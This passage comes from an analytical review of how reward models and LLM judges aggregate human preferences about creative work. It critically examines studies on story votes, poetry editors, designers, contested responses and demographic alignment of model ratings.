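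Ignoring strength of feeling is a fault in some cases but not others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns from users' choices to leave the grant out, because each choice gets the same weight whether it reflects a mild annoyance or an urgent need. They also warn that a system that follows the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging readers' ratings of poems would give extra weight to those who use the ends of the scale, whether or not they feel more strongly.

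### Where real training departs from the theorem

Real reward models don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Data are finite, so scores contain sampling error, and developers don't always sample pairs evenly. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry and Borda rankings may differ when some pairs are compared more often than others. In the four-poem example with equal groups, A beats C and loses to D. If labellers compared A with C much more often than with D, A's score would rise.

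The winner also depends on which works are compared. In the earlier case where the A group supplies 70% of the labels, A wins by 2.25 to 2. Adding two near-copies of D puts B ahead by 3.70 to 3.65, because B beats each copy with 85% of the labels and A beats each with only 70%. Language models often produce many variants of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but the developer must decide which answers count as similar.

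The assumption that the reward function is unrestricted fails most seriously. A real reward model computes every score from the same parameters, so improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another. In a simplified model whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, there are cases where every labeller prefers one answer but the trained model ranks it below the other, which no standard voting rule would do. This result shows only that such failures are possible, but it means "Borda count" describes what reward-model training aims for more reliably than what it produces.

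### What a single score leaves out

With three equal groups, the fitted scores for A, C and D in the four-poem example are tied, and B's is 0.69 higher. The model correctly predicts that two thirds of readers prefer B to each other poem. But it also predicts an even split between A and C, when two thirds prefer A. No set of scores could improve the predictions for all three pairs among A, C and D, because majorities prefer A to C, C to D and D to A.

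The loss grows when developers use the scores to train another model. In the standard method, training ideally multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where β controls how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. If a model first produces the four poems equally often, B's share rises to 40% at β = 1 and 91% at β = 5, where the model would rarely write the poems that readers liked best.

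A score learned from people's choices, like an average rating, can't distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one. Collecting more labels doesn't help if each person compares only one pair. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the mix of preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores. In one version, each answer gets a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted chance that a beats b is

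Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. A large σ pulls the prediction towards 50%. A polarizing poem sometimes beats strong rivals and sometimes loses to weak ones, and the model can fit this pattern by raising σ.

The researchers tested the method on pairs of chatbot answers. Some labels identified the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, but the data didn't indicate which criterion applied. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion so that the prompt would not reveal which one applied. They then estimated r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers account for. It was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture, so the method had detected that the labels followed conflicting standards. The comparable share for the Vienna women's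 ratings of abstract art is about 0.19, so an art reward model's training data would contain much more hidden context.

The spread also helped with safety. On 187 pairs of one safe and one harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. A version that scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution did so in 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Penalizing disagreement this way makes sense for dangerous advice, but it would rank contested poems even lower than the Borda count does.

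### Reading a judge's whole distribution of verdicts

A model judge's probabilities for the possible scores already form a distribution, from which the developer can take the mode or compute a mean:

mean = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + K × P(K)

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two versions of a story set in a marketplace, scored from 1 to 5. The most probable score (the mode) is 5 for both, but the means are 3.84 and 3.31. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that taking the mode can give the same score to very different distributions.

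Wang and colleagues compared the mean with the mode using GPT-4o and three smaller models on two collections of chatbot answers with human-checked preferences. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the models scored answers one at a time without written reasoning, switching from the mode to the mean raised accuracy on one collection from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ties explain most of the gain. The mode gave both answers the same score in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's, and the mean picked the right answer in about 70% of those pairs. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that averaging usually beats taking the most likely score, although the best range of scores varied with the judge and the dataset.

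Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict narrowed the distribution. For GPT-4o's single-answer scores, the standard deviation fell from about 0.10 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. When judges gave scores and the researchers took the mean, the results were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. Reasoning usually helped when the judge just named the better answer. Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per setting, and the models they used are now old.

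These gains don't show that the distribution represents human disagreement. On one of the two collections, the accuracy figures cover only pairs on which human judges were unanimous, so they measure how well a judge finds a consensus. The spread of the judge's verdicts there correlated only weakly with how much people disagreed, at 0.14 to 0.27 in most settings. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) compared the judge's distribution with the human one directly, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for non-overlapping ones. An untrained 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 0.565 across 14 benchmarks. A small correction to its internal state, learned from individual ratings, reduced this to 0.352.

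Developers can instead ask a model to predict how people's answers would divide. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers. Asking for a percentage almost always worked better than sampling ten answers and counting them. Written reasoning helped ordinary chat models here, perhaps because the task was to consider other people's views. But on items that divided people, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons.

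### Why the theorem does not cover pretraining

Theorem 3.1 describes an ideal learner of preference data, but pretraining teaches a model to predict text. If 60% of reviews in some context call a poem moving and 40% call it dull, the best prediction assigns those opinions probabilities of 60% and 40%. An ideal pretrained model therefore doesn't need to pool the two opinions into a mean or a Borda count. They become one verdict later, when somebody prompts the model and reads off an answer.

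The proportions also don't count people equally. A critic with 500 published reviews supplies 500 examples, while a reader who never writes supplies none. Reviewers also choose what to write about, so the record doesn't resemble a set of votes on randomly chosen pairs.

Post-training does include preference data, and there the theorem comes closer to applying, although the base model also affects what a reward model learns. But the chatbot is trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly, not to score answers itself. If a developer then uses the chatbot to judge somebody else's poem, the theorem doesn't imply that the chatbot's verdict will follow the Borda count of the preferences in its training data.

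## Comparisons of model ratings with human ratings

Theory doesn't settle what a prompted model's judgments will reflect, so researchers compare them with human judgments. The result depends heavily on which people they choose for the comparison. In a study of poems, models agreed more with magazine editors than with lay readers, but in a study of short stories they agreed more with lay readers than with trained ones.

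### Votes on a story forum

Fein and colleagues built the LitBench test set from r/WritingPrompts, where many people write a story for the same prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The set has 2,480 pairs made from 3,543 stories, which average 550 words. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as the better one.

Raw vote counts can mislead, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the gap between the two had to be at least a quarter of the winner's total. The winner also had to be the newer story, so it had won with less time to collect votes. Longer stories still won 65% of the pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A reward model trained on data without this last step strongly preferred the longer story.

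Of ten off-the-shelf models tested as judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, picking the story with more votes in 73% of pairs. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two DeepSeek models scored 70% or 71%, and two small open models scored 58% and 60%. The researchers also trained their own judges on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum. A reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 78%, as did a model trained to answer "A" or "B". A version that wrote out its reasons first reached only 72%.

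Part of what the trained judges learned is specific to the forum. Fein and colleagues tried their best reward model on five other writing benchmarks, which mostly compare edited drafts of AI-written text. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth. Choosing between two edits is a different task from choosing between two stories, but a general sense of good writing should have carried over better.

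The researchers also looked for features that predict the votes. A simple model using 32 features that they could describe in words picked the winner in 61% of pairs. Stories tended to win if they described a character's inner thoughts, broke the fourth wall or had witty dialogue. They tended to lose if they explained an invented world at length or stayed closely focused on a first-person narrator. These are familiar literary preferences, though another audience might well have the opposite view on some of them.

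Upvotes are an imperfect reference, and Fein and colleagues mention social dynamics, humour, the time of posting and the author's reputation as reasons. People who upvoted one story may also never have opened the other, so their votes don't record a choice between the two. Some margins are small, since the filtering rules count 14 upvotes against 10 as a preference. If 24 people tossed coins to choose between two equally good stories, a split at least that uneven would occur 54% of the time, so some labels are probably noise that no judge can predict.

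The benchmark also does not include a score for individual human readers, so it is hard to say how far 73% is from the best possible result. The prompts the researchers tried included the template about Reddit upvotes, and they kept the prompt that worked best for each family of models, so a high score may reflect knowledge of Reddit users' habits. All the test stories date from 2023 or later, but this rules out prior exposure only for models with earlier training cut-offs, as Fein and colleagues noted in the first version of the paper.

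A small experiment did use direct human choices. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Between 10 and 13 crowd workers then compared each pair, and they chose the story the reward model had ranked best 56.4% of the time. Given the single-rater reliability implied by the Persian literary texts, even someone who knew every story's true average rating would agree with one reader on only about 61% to 65% of random pairs. But the best and worst of 64 stories should have been easier to tell apart than a random pair.

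### Poetry editors

*Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of reference, selection by editors. It treated the place of publication as the correct ranking of 90 poems that Carolyn Lamb and two colleagues had collected for a 2015 study. Thirty came from the magazine *Poetry*, 30 from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 from a beginners' forum, where none of them had received positive feedback.

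Non-experts' ratings in the 2015 study correlated negatively with this ranking, at −0.33 for quality and −0.35 for skill. Of the nine attributes they rated, only novelty correlated positively with it, at 0.38.

The model judges did far better. Each prompt contained 15 poems, five from each source, and asked the model to score them from 1 to 5 and list them in order. The researchers repeated this with 100 random sets and averaged each poem's position. For quality, Claude 3 Opus reached a correlation of 0.87 and GPT-4o reached 0.82. With three groups of 30, a correlation of 0.87 means that at most 16 of the 90 poems landed in the wrong third of the ranking. The non-experts' correlation for quality was −0.33. The 0.38 usually used for comparison was their correlation for novelty.

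Much of the judges' success came from telling the forum poems from the published ones. With 15 points for first place in a set of 15 and 1 point for last, Claude 3 Opus's rankings gave the *Poetry* poems an average of 11.7 points, the poems from smaller magazines 9.1 and the forum poems 3.3. The gap between the two groups of published poems was less than half the gap between the smaller magazines and the forum. A prize committee's shortlist would contain no obvious beginners' work, so the committee would need the harder distinction, the one between the two published groups.

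The models may also have recognized some of the poems, all of which were at least nine years old when the models were released. The models apparently saw each poem's author and title, since the required output format listed both. A model could have ranked a poem partly by the poet's reputation. The method that inspired the study, the Consensual Assessment Technique, keeps creators anonymous for this reason. None of the four experiments tested whether the models recognized the poems.

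Another result suggests that the judges ranked the poems on a general impression. The researchers asked separately how innovative each poem was, meaning unlike other poems, and how similar it was to other poems. Claude 3 Opus put the *Poetry* poems first and the forum poems last on both, although the two rankings should have been roughly opposite. The name of a criterion may therefore be a poor guide to what determined the score.

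When the models saw one poem at a time and had to label it good, medium or bad, the correlation fell to 0.57 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.62 for GPT-4o. They avoided the lowest label. Of the 90 poems, 30 belonged in the "bad" group, but GPT-4o called only 11 bad and a late-2023 version of GPT-4 called none bad. Sawicki and colleagues suspect that training encourages models to be moderate and to avoid negative feedback. Ranking removes the problem because it requires the models to put some poems below others.

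The judges did not reproduce the lay average. If they had, their rankings would have correlated negatively with place of publication. They may have learned editors' taste from criticism and published poetry, drawn on reputations found in their training data, or responded to polish that the beginners' poems lacked.

### Trained readers and model-written stories

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, by Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, reports the opposite pattern of agreement. The researchers asked 60 people and 60 language models to write creative stories of at most five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". After they removed stories of unusual length, 431 remained.

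Experts, lay readers and language models rated the stories and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. The experts were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience. The lay readers were 96 people in the United Kingdom, who rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings per story. The model judges were Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. The table gives the average creativity ratings on a five-point scale.

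| Judges | Human-written stories | Model-written stories | Correct guesses about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

Lay readers and model judges both rated the model-written stories higher, while experts rated the human-written ones higher by a similar margin. The model judges' scores for the human-written stories were almost the same as the lay readers', but their scores for the model-written ones were about 0.6 points higher. A bias toward model-written text would produce that extra margin, whereas averaging lay taste would not. The comparison is rough because the lay scores are medians and cover fewer stories.

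Ismayilzada and colleagues then used measurable features of the stories to predict the ratings. Experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed in meaning from the others written for the same words. Lay readers and model judges gave such stories lower ratings and preferred stories with more distinct words. The researchers conclude that linguistic complexity can look like creativity to an untrained reader.

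That conclusion goes further than the analysis allows. The model-written stories were longer and more alike, and the statistical model had no term for whether a person or a language model wrote each story. Any group that liked the model-written stories, for whatever reason, would therefore appear to like long vocabulary lists and dislike variety. Point of view could be one such reason, since the people wrote almost entirely in the first or second person and the models mostly in the third. The researchers would have to compare stories by the same kind of author to separate these explanations.

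The experts' ratings should also be read with some caution. The experts weren't told which stories models had written, but they could nearly always tell, and a dislike of AI writing may have lowered the scores they gave those stories. Lay readers guessed correctly four times out of five and still preferred the models' work, so recognizing AI writing doesn't necessarily lower a reader's scores. Two graduate students are also a small sample of expert taste.

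No single human population explains both the poetry and the story results. A judge that followed lay readers would not have produced the poetry results, and one that followed experts would not have produced the story results. A preference for polished, elaborate language could account for both, but neither study tested that directly.

### Professional designers

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges with professional graphic designers. Four image generators produced posters, logos, flyers and similar designs from written briefs. Two panels of five designers compared the four results for each brief in pairs. They judged 80 briefs for each of nine criteria, or 4,320 pairs in total. The criteria included typography, colour harmony, visual hierarchy and whether the design contained the text the brief asked for.

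Two designers from the same panel chose the same image in only about 58% of pairs. This is close to the agreement that the researchers calculated from existing data on people's rankings of sushi and ratings of films, and well below the agreement on photo-like AI images. The designers agreed most about whether the requested text appeared correctly and least about colour harmony.

None of the nine automatic judges predicted each panel's majority choice well. The best was HPSv2.1, a scorer trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, at 54.3%. Six vision-language models, which take both images and text, scored between 50.9% and 53.9%. LAION-Aesthetic-V2, which takes only the image and not the brief, scored 49.9%. It scored 41.1% on whether the requested text appeared correctly, which is worse than guessing. The six vision-language models were all open and of moderate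 size, so the results don't show how the strongest commercial models would do.

Zhu and colleagues compare these figures with a human ceiling of 74.1%, which makes the judges look worse than they are. The ceiling is the rate at which a designer agrees with a majority that includes the designer's own vote. A fairer comparison sets each designer against the other four, and the published vote splits are enough to calculate it:

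- On the 17.3% of pairs with a 5–0 vote, every designer agrees with the others.
- On the 36.1% with a 4–1 vote, four of the five designers do.
- On the 46.6% with a 3–2 vote, the three designers in the majority face a 2–2 tie among the others, and the two in the minority are outvoted. Counting a tie as half gives 30%.

The weighted total is about 60%. The automatic judges still fall short of that, but by about 6 points at best rather than 20.

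A small network trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%, about as accurate as another designer. The figure is probably slightly high, because the researchers appear to have used the same data to pick the best of several network designs and to score it. Even on unanimous pairs, the network was right only 65.3% of the time. Some of those pairs are less clear than they look, since five people guessing at random would all agree on 6.25% of pairs.

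HPSv2.1 was trained on a very large set of human preferences and still couldn't predict the designers' judgements. One group's pooled preferences about one kind of image may be a poor guide to another group's judgement of another kind. Because both the people and the images differed, TASTE can't show which difference mattered more.

The order of the images also affected the vision-language models' choices. The researchers showed the models each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Each model contradicted itself on between 44% and 87% of pairs by picking the same position both times. When a model chose the same image in both orders, it agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time. The models that contradicted themselves most often had the highest agreement on the remaining pairs. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as stronger perception, but a simpler explanation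 is that these models gave consistent answers only on the easiest pairs.

The researchers also argue that the designers did not belong to opposed camps. Such camps can produce cycles of majority preference, like the one among A, C and D in the four-poem example, but cycles were no more common than expected by chance. This rules out some kinds of division, but not the simplest kind, in which a panel splits into two camps with fixed rankings. The larger camp then wins every vote and no cycle appears. A judge trained on the majority's choices could therefore have learned only the larger camp's preferences.

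### Responses that people disagree about

A panel of five is too small to show how opinion divides on a single item. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected judgments from 25 people per item. The researchers took 50 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, such as for slogans, stories and jokes, and chose 15 varied model-written responses to each. People rated these 750 responses from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings, and compared 500 pairs of responses, giving another 12,500 labels. The raters were 2,296 English speakers, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada.

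The researchers compared average human ratings with three kinds of automatic score. The first was based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. They calculated it with 56 language models and reversed it so that more predictable responses scored higher. The other two were the scores of six reward models and the ratings of two model judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus, each given two sets of instructions. Across all 750 responses, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for predictability, 0.33 for reward models and 0.31 for model judges. Individual reward models ranged from 0.08 to 0.46, and GPT-4o reached 0.43 when it rated overall quality.

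Jiang and colleagues report that these correlations drop when the responses are similar in quality, and also when people disagree about them. They conclude that automatic judges assume a single consensus about quality and handle diverse preferences badly. (A 2026 re-evaluation by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputes three of the paper's claims about the sameness of model-generated text, but not its human-rating results.)

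Some drop is inevitable, however. Height predicts success at basketball much better among all adults than among professional players, who are nearly all tall. In the same way, a judge's correlation with human ratings falls when the human ratings cover a narrower range, even if the judge is just as sensitive to quality as before. If r is the correlation in the full set and u is the standard deviation of the human averages in the subset divided by that in the full set, the expected correlation in the subset is

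r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

For their strictest version of the first test, Jiang and colleagues removed responses whose average ratings were far from the middle, leaving 598 of the 750. If the averages follow a bell curve, this cut-off reduces their standard deviation by about 31%. The last column of the table shows the correlation that the narrower range alone would produce.

| Automatic score | All 750 responses | 598 similar responses | Expected from range alone |
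|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 reward model (8B) | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o, overall quality | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| INF-ORM reward model (70B) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Predictability to Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The narrower range accounts for about three quarters of GPT-4o's fall and all of the Tulu model's. A stricter selection gives a similar result. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the 40% of responses with the most similar averages, the mean correlation was 0.15 for predictability, 0.10 for reward models and 0.12 for model judges. The formula predicts 0.11, 0.10 and 0.10. These predictions are approximate because real ratings do not follow a perfect bell curve, but they suggest that a special weakness on close calls would explain little of the fall.

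The correlations fell much less when the researchers picked the most similar responses within each request, and some correlations for predictability rose. This selection keeps the differences between requests, so the overall range stays wider. The correlations across all 750 responses therefore partly reflect which requests got good answers in general. They don't separately measure how well a judge ranks answers to the same request, which is what someone choosing between two slogans for one product needs.

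The test on contested items has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues ranked the responses by entropy, which is highest when the 25 ratings spread evenly over the five scores. A perfectly even spread has an average of 3, so the averages of the most contested responses tend to fall within a narrow range.

The average ratings of contested responses are also noisier. With ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5, the average of 25 raters has a standard error of about 0.28. If the true averages of a group of contested responses had a standard deviation of only 0.2, a judge that gave every response its true average would correlate at just 0.58 with the measured averages. Low agreement in such a group may therefore reflect noise in the human averages as much as errors by the judge.

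Whether the correlation drops on contested responses depends on how disagreement is measured. For model judges, the correlation was 0.31 on the full set, 0.28 on the 60 responses with the highest entropy, and 0.07 on the top 30. With a measure of disagreement that corrects for chance, it was 0.32 on the top 30. For reward models, one measure gave 0.38 on the top 30, compared with 0.33 on the full set. Jiang and colleagues describe their findings as consistent across methods, but these figures aren't. With only 30 responses, a correlation can easily be off by 0.3 in either direction.

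The correlation between predictability and average human ratings fell from 0.36 to 0.17 on the 120 responses where people disagreed most, as measured by entropy, and to 0.05 on the top 90. It also fell under other measures of disagreement, though sometimes by less. Predictable text seems to get higher ratings mainly where people broadly agree, perhaps because some unpredictable responses are plainly broken. The model judges' ratings still had a correlation of 0.25 with the human averages on the same 90 responses, so the judges were probably responding to more than predictability.

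Correlation is also the wrong measure for one of the paper's main concerns, that reward models give very different scores to responses that people like equally. Multiplying all of a judge's scores by ten leaves its correlations unchanged. A direct test would compare how much the judge's scores vary among responses with the same human average with how much they vary among responses that people rate differently.

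### From averages to individual people

All these comparisons use combined human ratings, which are usually easier to match than one person's. In *Artificial Hivemind*, GPT-4o's scores have a correlation of 0.43 with averages of 25 human ratings. If single ratings in that study were as reliable as Broukhim and colleagues found them to be for written chatbot answers, GPT-4o's correlation with one person's ratings would be only about 0.23. Given a random pair of responses, it would pick the one that person preferred about 57% of the time. Under the same assumption, a judge using only the true averages could do so at most about 66% of the time.

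To exceed that ceiling, a judge needs information about the person, such as the 100 ratings per person that Higashi's model used. Most comparisons of model judges use much less information about each person. Reddit's vote totals don't identify the voters at all, and the participants in *Artificial Hivemind* supplied about 14 labels each on average.

TASTE keeps track of each designer, and its results show how a person's taste can disappear from the training data. In the panel that judged aesthetics, one designer was in the most-disagreeing pair of designers on all five criteria. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving such designers less weight in training or collecting a second round of their judgements. Giving them less weight makes sense if the judge is meant to match the panel, but it discounts the most useful data if the unusual designer is the one who will use the judge. Each designer compared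 each pair only once, so only a second round, like the repeat session in Vienna, could show whether the unusual choices reflect a stable taste that a personal judge could learn.

### Why a high score doesn't reveal its cause

Agreement scores are useful for deciding whether a model judge can replace a particular panel on similar work. A magazine whose editors reject most submissions quickly could reasonably test a judge on past submissions and use it for the first cut. A low score can also be informative when the panel's members agree with each other, because differences in taste then explain little of the judge's failure to predict their verdicts.

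A high score is harder to interpret because very different rules can produce it. Suppose a rule for the short-story study scored stories only by who wrote them, giving all model-written stories one score and all human-written stories a lower one. Based on the published averages, and assuming equal numbers of human and model stories, these scores would correlate at about 0.61 with the lay readers' ratings and about −0.68 with the experts'. A comparison with lay readers alone would therefore make the rule seem fairly good at judging creativity, even though it ignores the text of the stories.

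In *Artificial Hivemind*, a text's predictability correlated with average human ratings slightly better than the scores of the typical reward model or model judge did. A judge that only favored predictable text could therefore appear to have learned people's preferences when it had learned none. Controlled tests can examine whether a judge has this tendency.

People can also share a bias with the judge. Longer stories won most of the unfiltered Reddit pairs, so a judge that favours length would agree with the votes more often than chance. It might have learned this preference from readers who enjoy longer stories, from readers who mistake length for effort, or from some unrelated part of its training. Its verdicts would be the same in all three cases as long as longer stories keep winning. Fein and colleagues removed the link between length and votes, so favouring longer stories no longer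 helps a judge match the votes, but this corrects only for length and not for other shared biases.

With a million pairs of the same kind, researchers could measure a judge's agreement with Reddit almost exactly and still not know whether the judge tracks readers' taste or something that usually accompanies it, such as length. To separate the two, they need items that readers disagree about, or stories that someone has lengthened without improving them.

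## Whose preferences the ratings match, and what happens in use

Researchers can't tell whose taste a judge follows without knowing who the human raters were, and most preference data don't include this. The fourth premise is that the people behind the data are not a fair sample of humanity. This is easy to confirm for language. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that French made up 0.16% of the training text for the open model Llama 2 and 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. To fill the gap, the French government set up a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers, and it had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. But the visitors are self-selected and the site doesn't record who they are, so nobody can use the votes to check whether, say, teachers and teenagers prefer different answers.

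A skewed sample doesn't always change the verdict, as the four-poem example showed, so researchers also have to check whose ratings a judge matches.

### Comparing a judge with groups of people

To test directly whose taste a judge matches, researchers compare its scores with ratings of the same works by people who have stated their age, gender, education or other background. They measure how closely the judge agrees with each group and how closely the groups agree with each other. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.60 with the average ratings of graduates and at 0.50 with those of non-graduates. If the two groups have the same taste, the judge can't be favouring the graduates' taste. The correlation may be lower for non-graduates because fewer of them rated the works, which would make their average noisier.

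Li, Po and colleagues (2025), in *AesBiasBench*, compared 19 models with groups of human raters. The models take both images and text, and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The main dataset, PARA, has 31,220 images and 438 raters of known age, gender and education. For each image, the models did three tasks:

- **Perception:** judge technical qualities such as sharpness and lighting as positive, normal or negative.
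- **Assessment:** judge composition and overall appeal on the same scale.
- **Empathy:** pick the emotion the image evokes from eight options, including awe, fear and amusement.

Each prompt had two versions. One named no group, and the other began with "As a" and a group, such as an age range.

Li and colleagues measure bias separately from alignment with people. Their first bias measure, Identity Frequency Disparity (IFD), shows how much a model's answers change with the group in the prompt:

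IFD = Σ |p(answer, group) − p(answer, category)| / (number of categories × number of answers)

Here p(answer, group) is how often the model gives an answer when the prompt names that group, and p(answer, category) is how often it gives that answer across all groups in the category, such as all ages. The sum runs over every answer and group. The second bias measure, Normalized Representation Disparity (NRD), measures how unevenly each answer is spread across groups for each type of image. Both measures are zero when naming a group makes no difference. That is ideal for a judge meant to ignore identity, but a judge meant to predict each group's taste should score zero only if the groups have the same taste.

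The alignment score therefore compares the model's answers with those of real people in a group. It subtracts the average similarity for all groups in the category, so it shows which group the model fits best but not whether it fits any group well.

In the InternVL2.5 family, IFD fell as the models got bigger. On LAPIS, the art dataset that Higashi reanalysed, it went from 0.47 for the 2-billion-parameter version to 0.20 for the 38-billion-parameter one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the highest value, 1.15. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but NRD on the same dataset fits that conclusion less well, because it more than doubled for age, gender, region and education between the 26-billion and 38-billion versions.

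The two measures also give conflicting results on the empathy task, where IFD was lower than on the other tasks but NRD indicated particularly strong bias. This is partly because IFD divides by the number of possible answers, which is eight for the empathy task and three for the others, so the same overall shift produces a smaller value.

The table shows which human group most often had the highest alignment score, with the number of models out of 19 in brackets.

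| Task | Gender, no group named | Gender, group named | Age, no group named | Age, group named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | women (17) | women (15) | 22–25 (12) | 22–25 (10) |
| Assessment | women (17) | women (14) | 22–25 (17) | 22–25 (15) |
| Empathy | women (17) | men (17) | 18–21 (8) | 30–34 (8) |

When the assessment named no group, 17 of the 19 models also matched university-educated raters best. These 17 results aren't independent evidence that the models have the taste of young, educated women, because all 19 models were compared with the same human ratings. Li and colleagues also don't report how closely the human groups agreed with each other. If women's averages in PARA were less noisy, because more women took part or because they agreed more among themselves, nearly every model would seem closer to women.

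The result also fits the four-premise argument only partly. Fein and colleagues report that Reddit's opinions come disproportionately from educated, middle-aged men. If the same is true of the web as a whole, a judge that averaged the web's opinions should match the preferences of men in their forties better than those of women in their early twenties.

### What happens when a prompt names a group

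On the empathy task, naming a gender in the prompt reversed the pattern. Li and colleagues published the size of the change for 15 models, and 13 of them gave answers less similar to those of real women. Similarity to women's answers fell by 0.38 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and by 0.12 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Claude's similarity to men's answers rose by 0.12. Claude also picked fear more often when the prompt named women, younger people or less educated people.

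Asking a model to answer as a woman tests what it has learned to associate with women, not whose taste it applies when the prompt doesn't say whom to answer as. A model could have an accurate picture of every group's taste and still follow one group's by default. It could also have a crude picture of every group without favoring any of them.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested the two separately on 23 open models. The texts were workplace emails rated for politeness, tweets rated for intimacy and Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, 7,210 in all, with 971 raters. The researchers read off the probability that a model gave to each point on a five-point scale and compared this with the spread of a group's ratings. Their similarity score is

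s = 1 − (average number of steps the probability must move to match the group) / 4

so 1 means identical distributions and 0 means that they sit at opposite ends of the scale.

When the prompt named no group, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones (those trained to act as assistants) matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. Every model matched people with a college degree better than those with less education or a graduate degree. The models matched men and women almost equally well. The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.047 is like moving about a fifth of the probability by one step on the scale. Groups with few raters per text tend to get lower scores, so Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of raters. The gaps shrank, but the groups stayed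 in the same order for the instruction-tuned models and most of the base models.

Naming a group in the prompt improved 10 of the 11 base models. It had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned models on average, because gains for White raters and men offset losses for Black raters, Asian raters and women. On offensiveness, Black raters' scores were 0.052 above the overall mean on a scale from 0 to 1, but asking instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black person raised their scores by 0.080. Women's scores were almost exactly average, yet the prompt for women raised the models' scores by 0.039. On politeness, Asian raters scored the emails below average, but the prompt for Asian raters raised the models' scores. The models seem to have learned to rate as if members of these groups take offence more easily, even where the real ratings don't show it.

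The models also rated the emails as less polite than any group of raters did. With no group named, the models' average was 0.38, compared with 0.58 for the human raters. The averages for White, Black and Asian raters were all within 0.03 of the overall human average. A model that had learned the average opinion of White graduates, or of any other group in the data, would not be 0.20 too low. At least on this task, the models' miscalibration matters far more than which group's ratings they match most closely.

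Information about an individual predicts their ratings better than a group label does. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026), a language model interviewed people about their taste, and a system that combined their answers with features of the images predicted their ratings better than human predictors did. The human predictors tended to drift towards their own taste. The system's prediction error was smaller than the variation in people's own ratings over time, which left little room for better prediction.

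### Small and unstable differences between groups

Earlier studies disagreed about which groups models match. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that models' answers to opinion surveys matched those of some demographic groups better than others. The same year, the NLPositionality project recruited online volunteers to label social media posts. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project found models' judgments of offensiveness best matched those of Asian Americans. Two other studies, both using the POPQUORN dataset, disagreed about whether models match women better than men.

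Alipour's team compared labels from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with about 220,000 human labels from five datasets of offensive or hateful language. The only difference that appeared in all five was that the models' labels correlated less well with Black raters' averages than with White raters'. Gender and ethnicity together explained very little of whether a model gave the same label as a person (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means they explain nothing). Adding how hard the text was to label, how readily the person took offence, and how typical the person was of their group raised the pseudo-R² to 0.213.

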